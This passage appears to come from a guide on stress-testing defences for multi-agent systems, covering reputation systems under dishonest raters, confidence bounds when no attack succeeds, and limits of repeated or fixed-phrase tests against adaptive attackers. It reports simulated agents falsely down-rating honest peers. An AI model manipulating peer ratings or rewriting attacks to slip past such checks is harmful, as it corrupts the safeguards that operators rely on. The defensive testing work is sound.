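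The test should also continue after the system has caught the attacker. In simulations for *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), agents that had been caught received little work while the evidence against them faded. Other agents then started using them again, and the system had to flag them a second time. Some simulated agents also gave honest peers the lowest rating. These dishonest raters did little harm while they were a minority, but the system wrongly flagged almost all honest agents once dishonest raters approached half of all raters. If agents can affect each other's scores, the test should increase the number of dishonest raters until the system fails.

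### What a zero means

If an attack succeeds with probability u in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of u that makes this chance 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n attack trials succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is roughly 3/n. With no successful attack in 120 trials, the bound is about 2.5%, so a defence that fails once in 40 attacks could still have produced this result. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a success.

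Repeating the same cases adds less information than testing new ones. In Bhowmik's study, sanitisation blocked none of 2,250 turns, but these were the same 750 turns run three times, and a fixed list of phrases gives the same result each time. The upper bound on the false alarm rate is therefore 0.4%, based on 750 trials, rather than the 0.13% that 2,250 different turns would give. A bound from an attack test also applies only to the kind of attack tested. If no fixed false claims get through, that doesn't show how the system would perform against an attacker who rewrites them after each failure.

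In the migration script, a builder could justify skipping the new check for claims with the highest belief weight only if at most about 0.5% of them are false, since the break-even point is 0.995. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600 independently checked claims with none false, whereas rereading the configuration file takes a minute.
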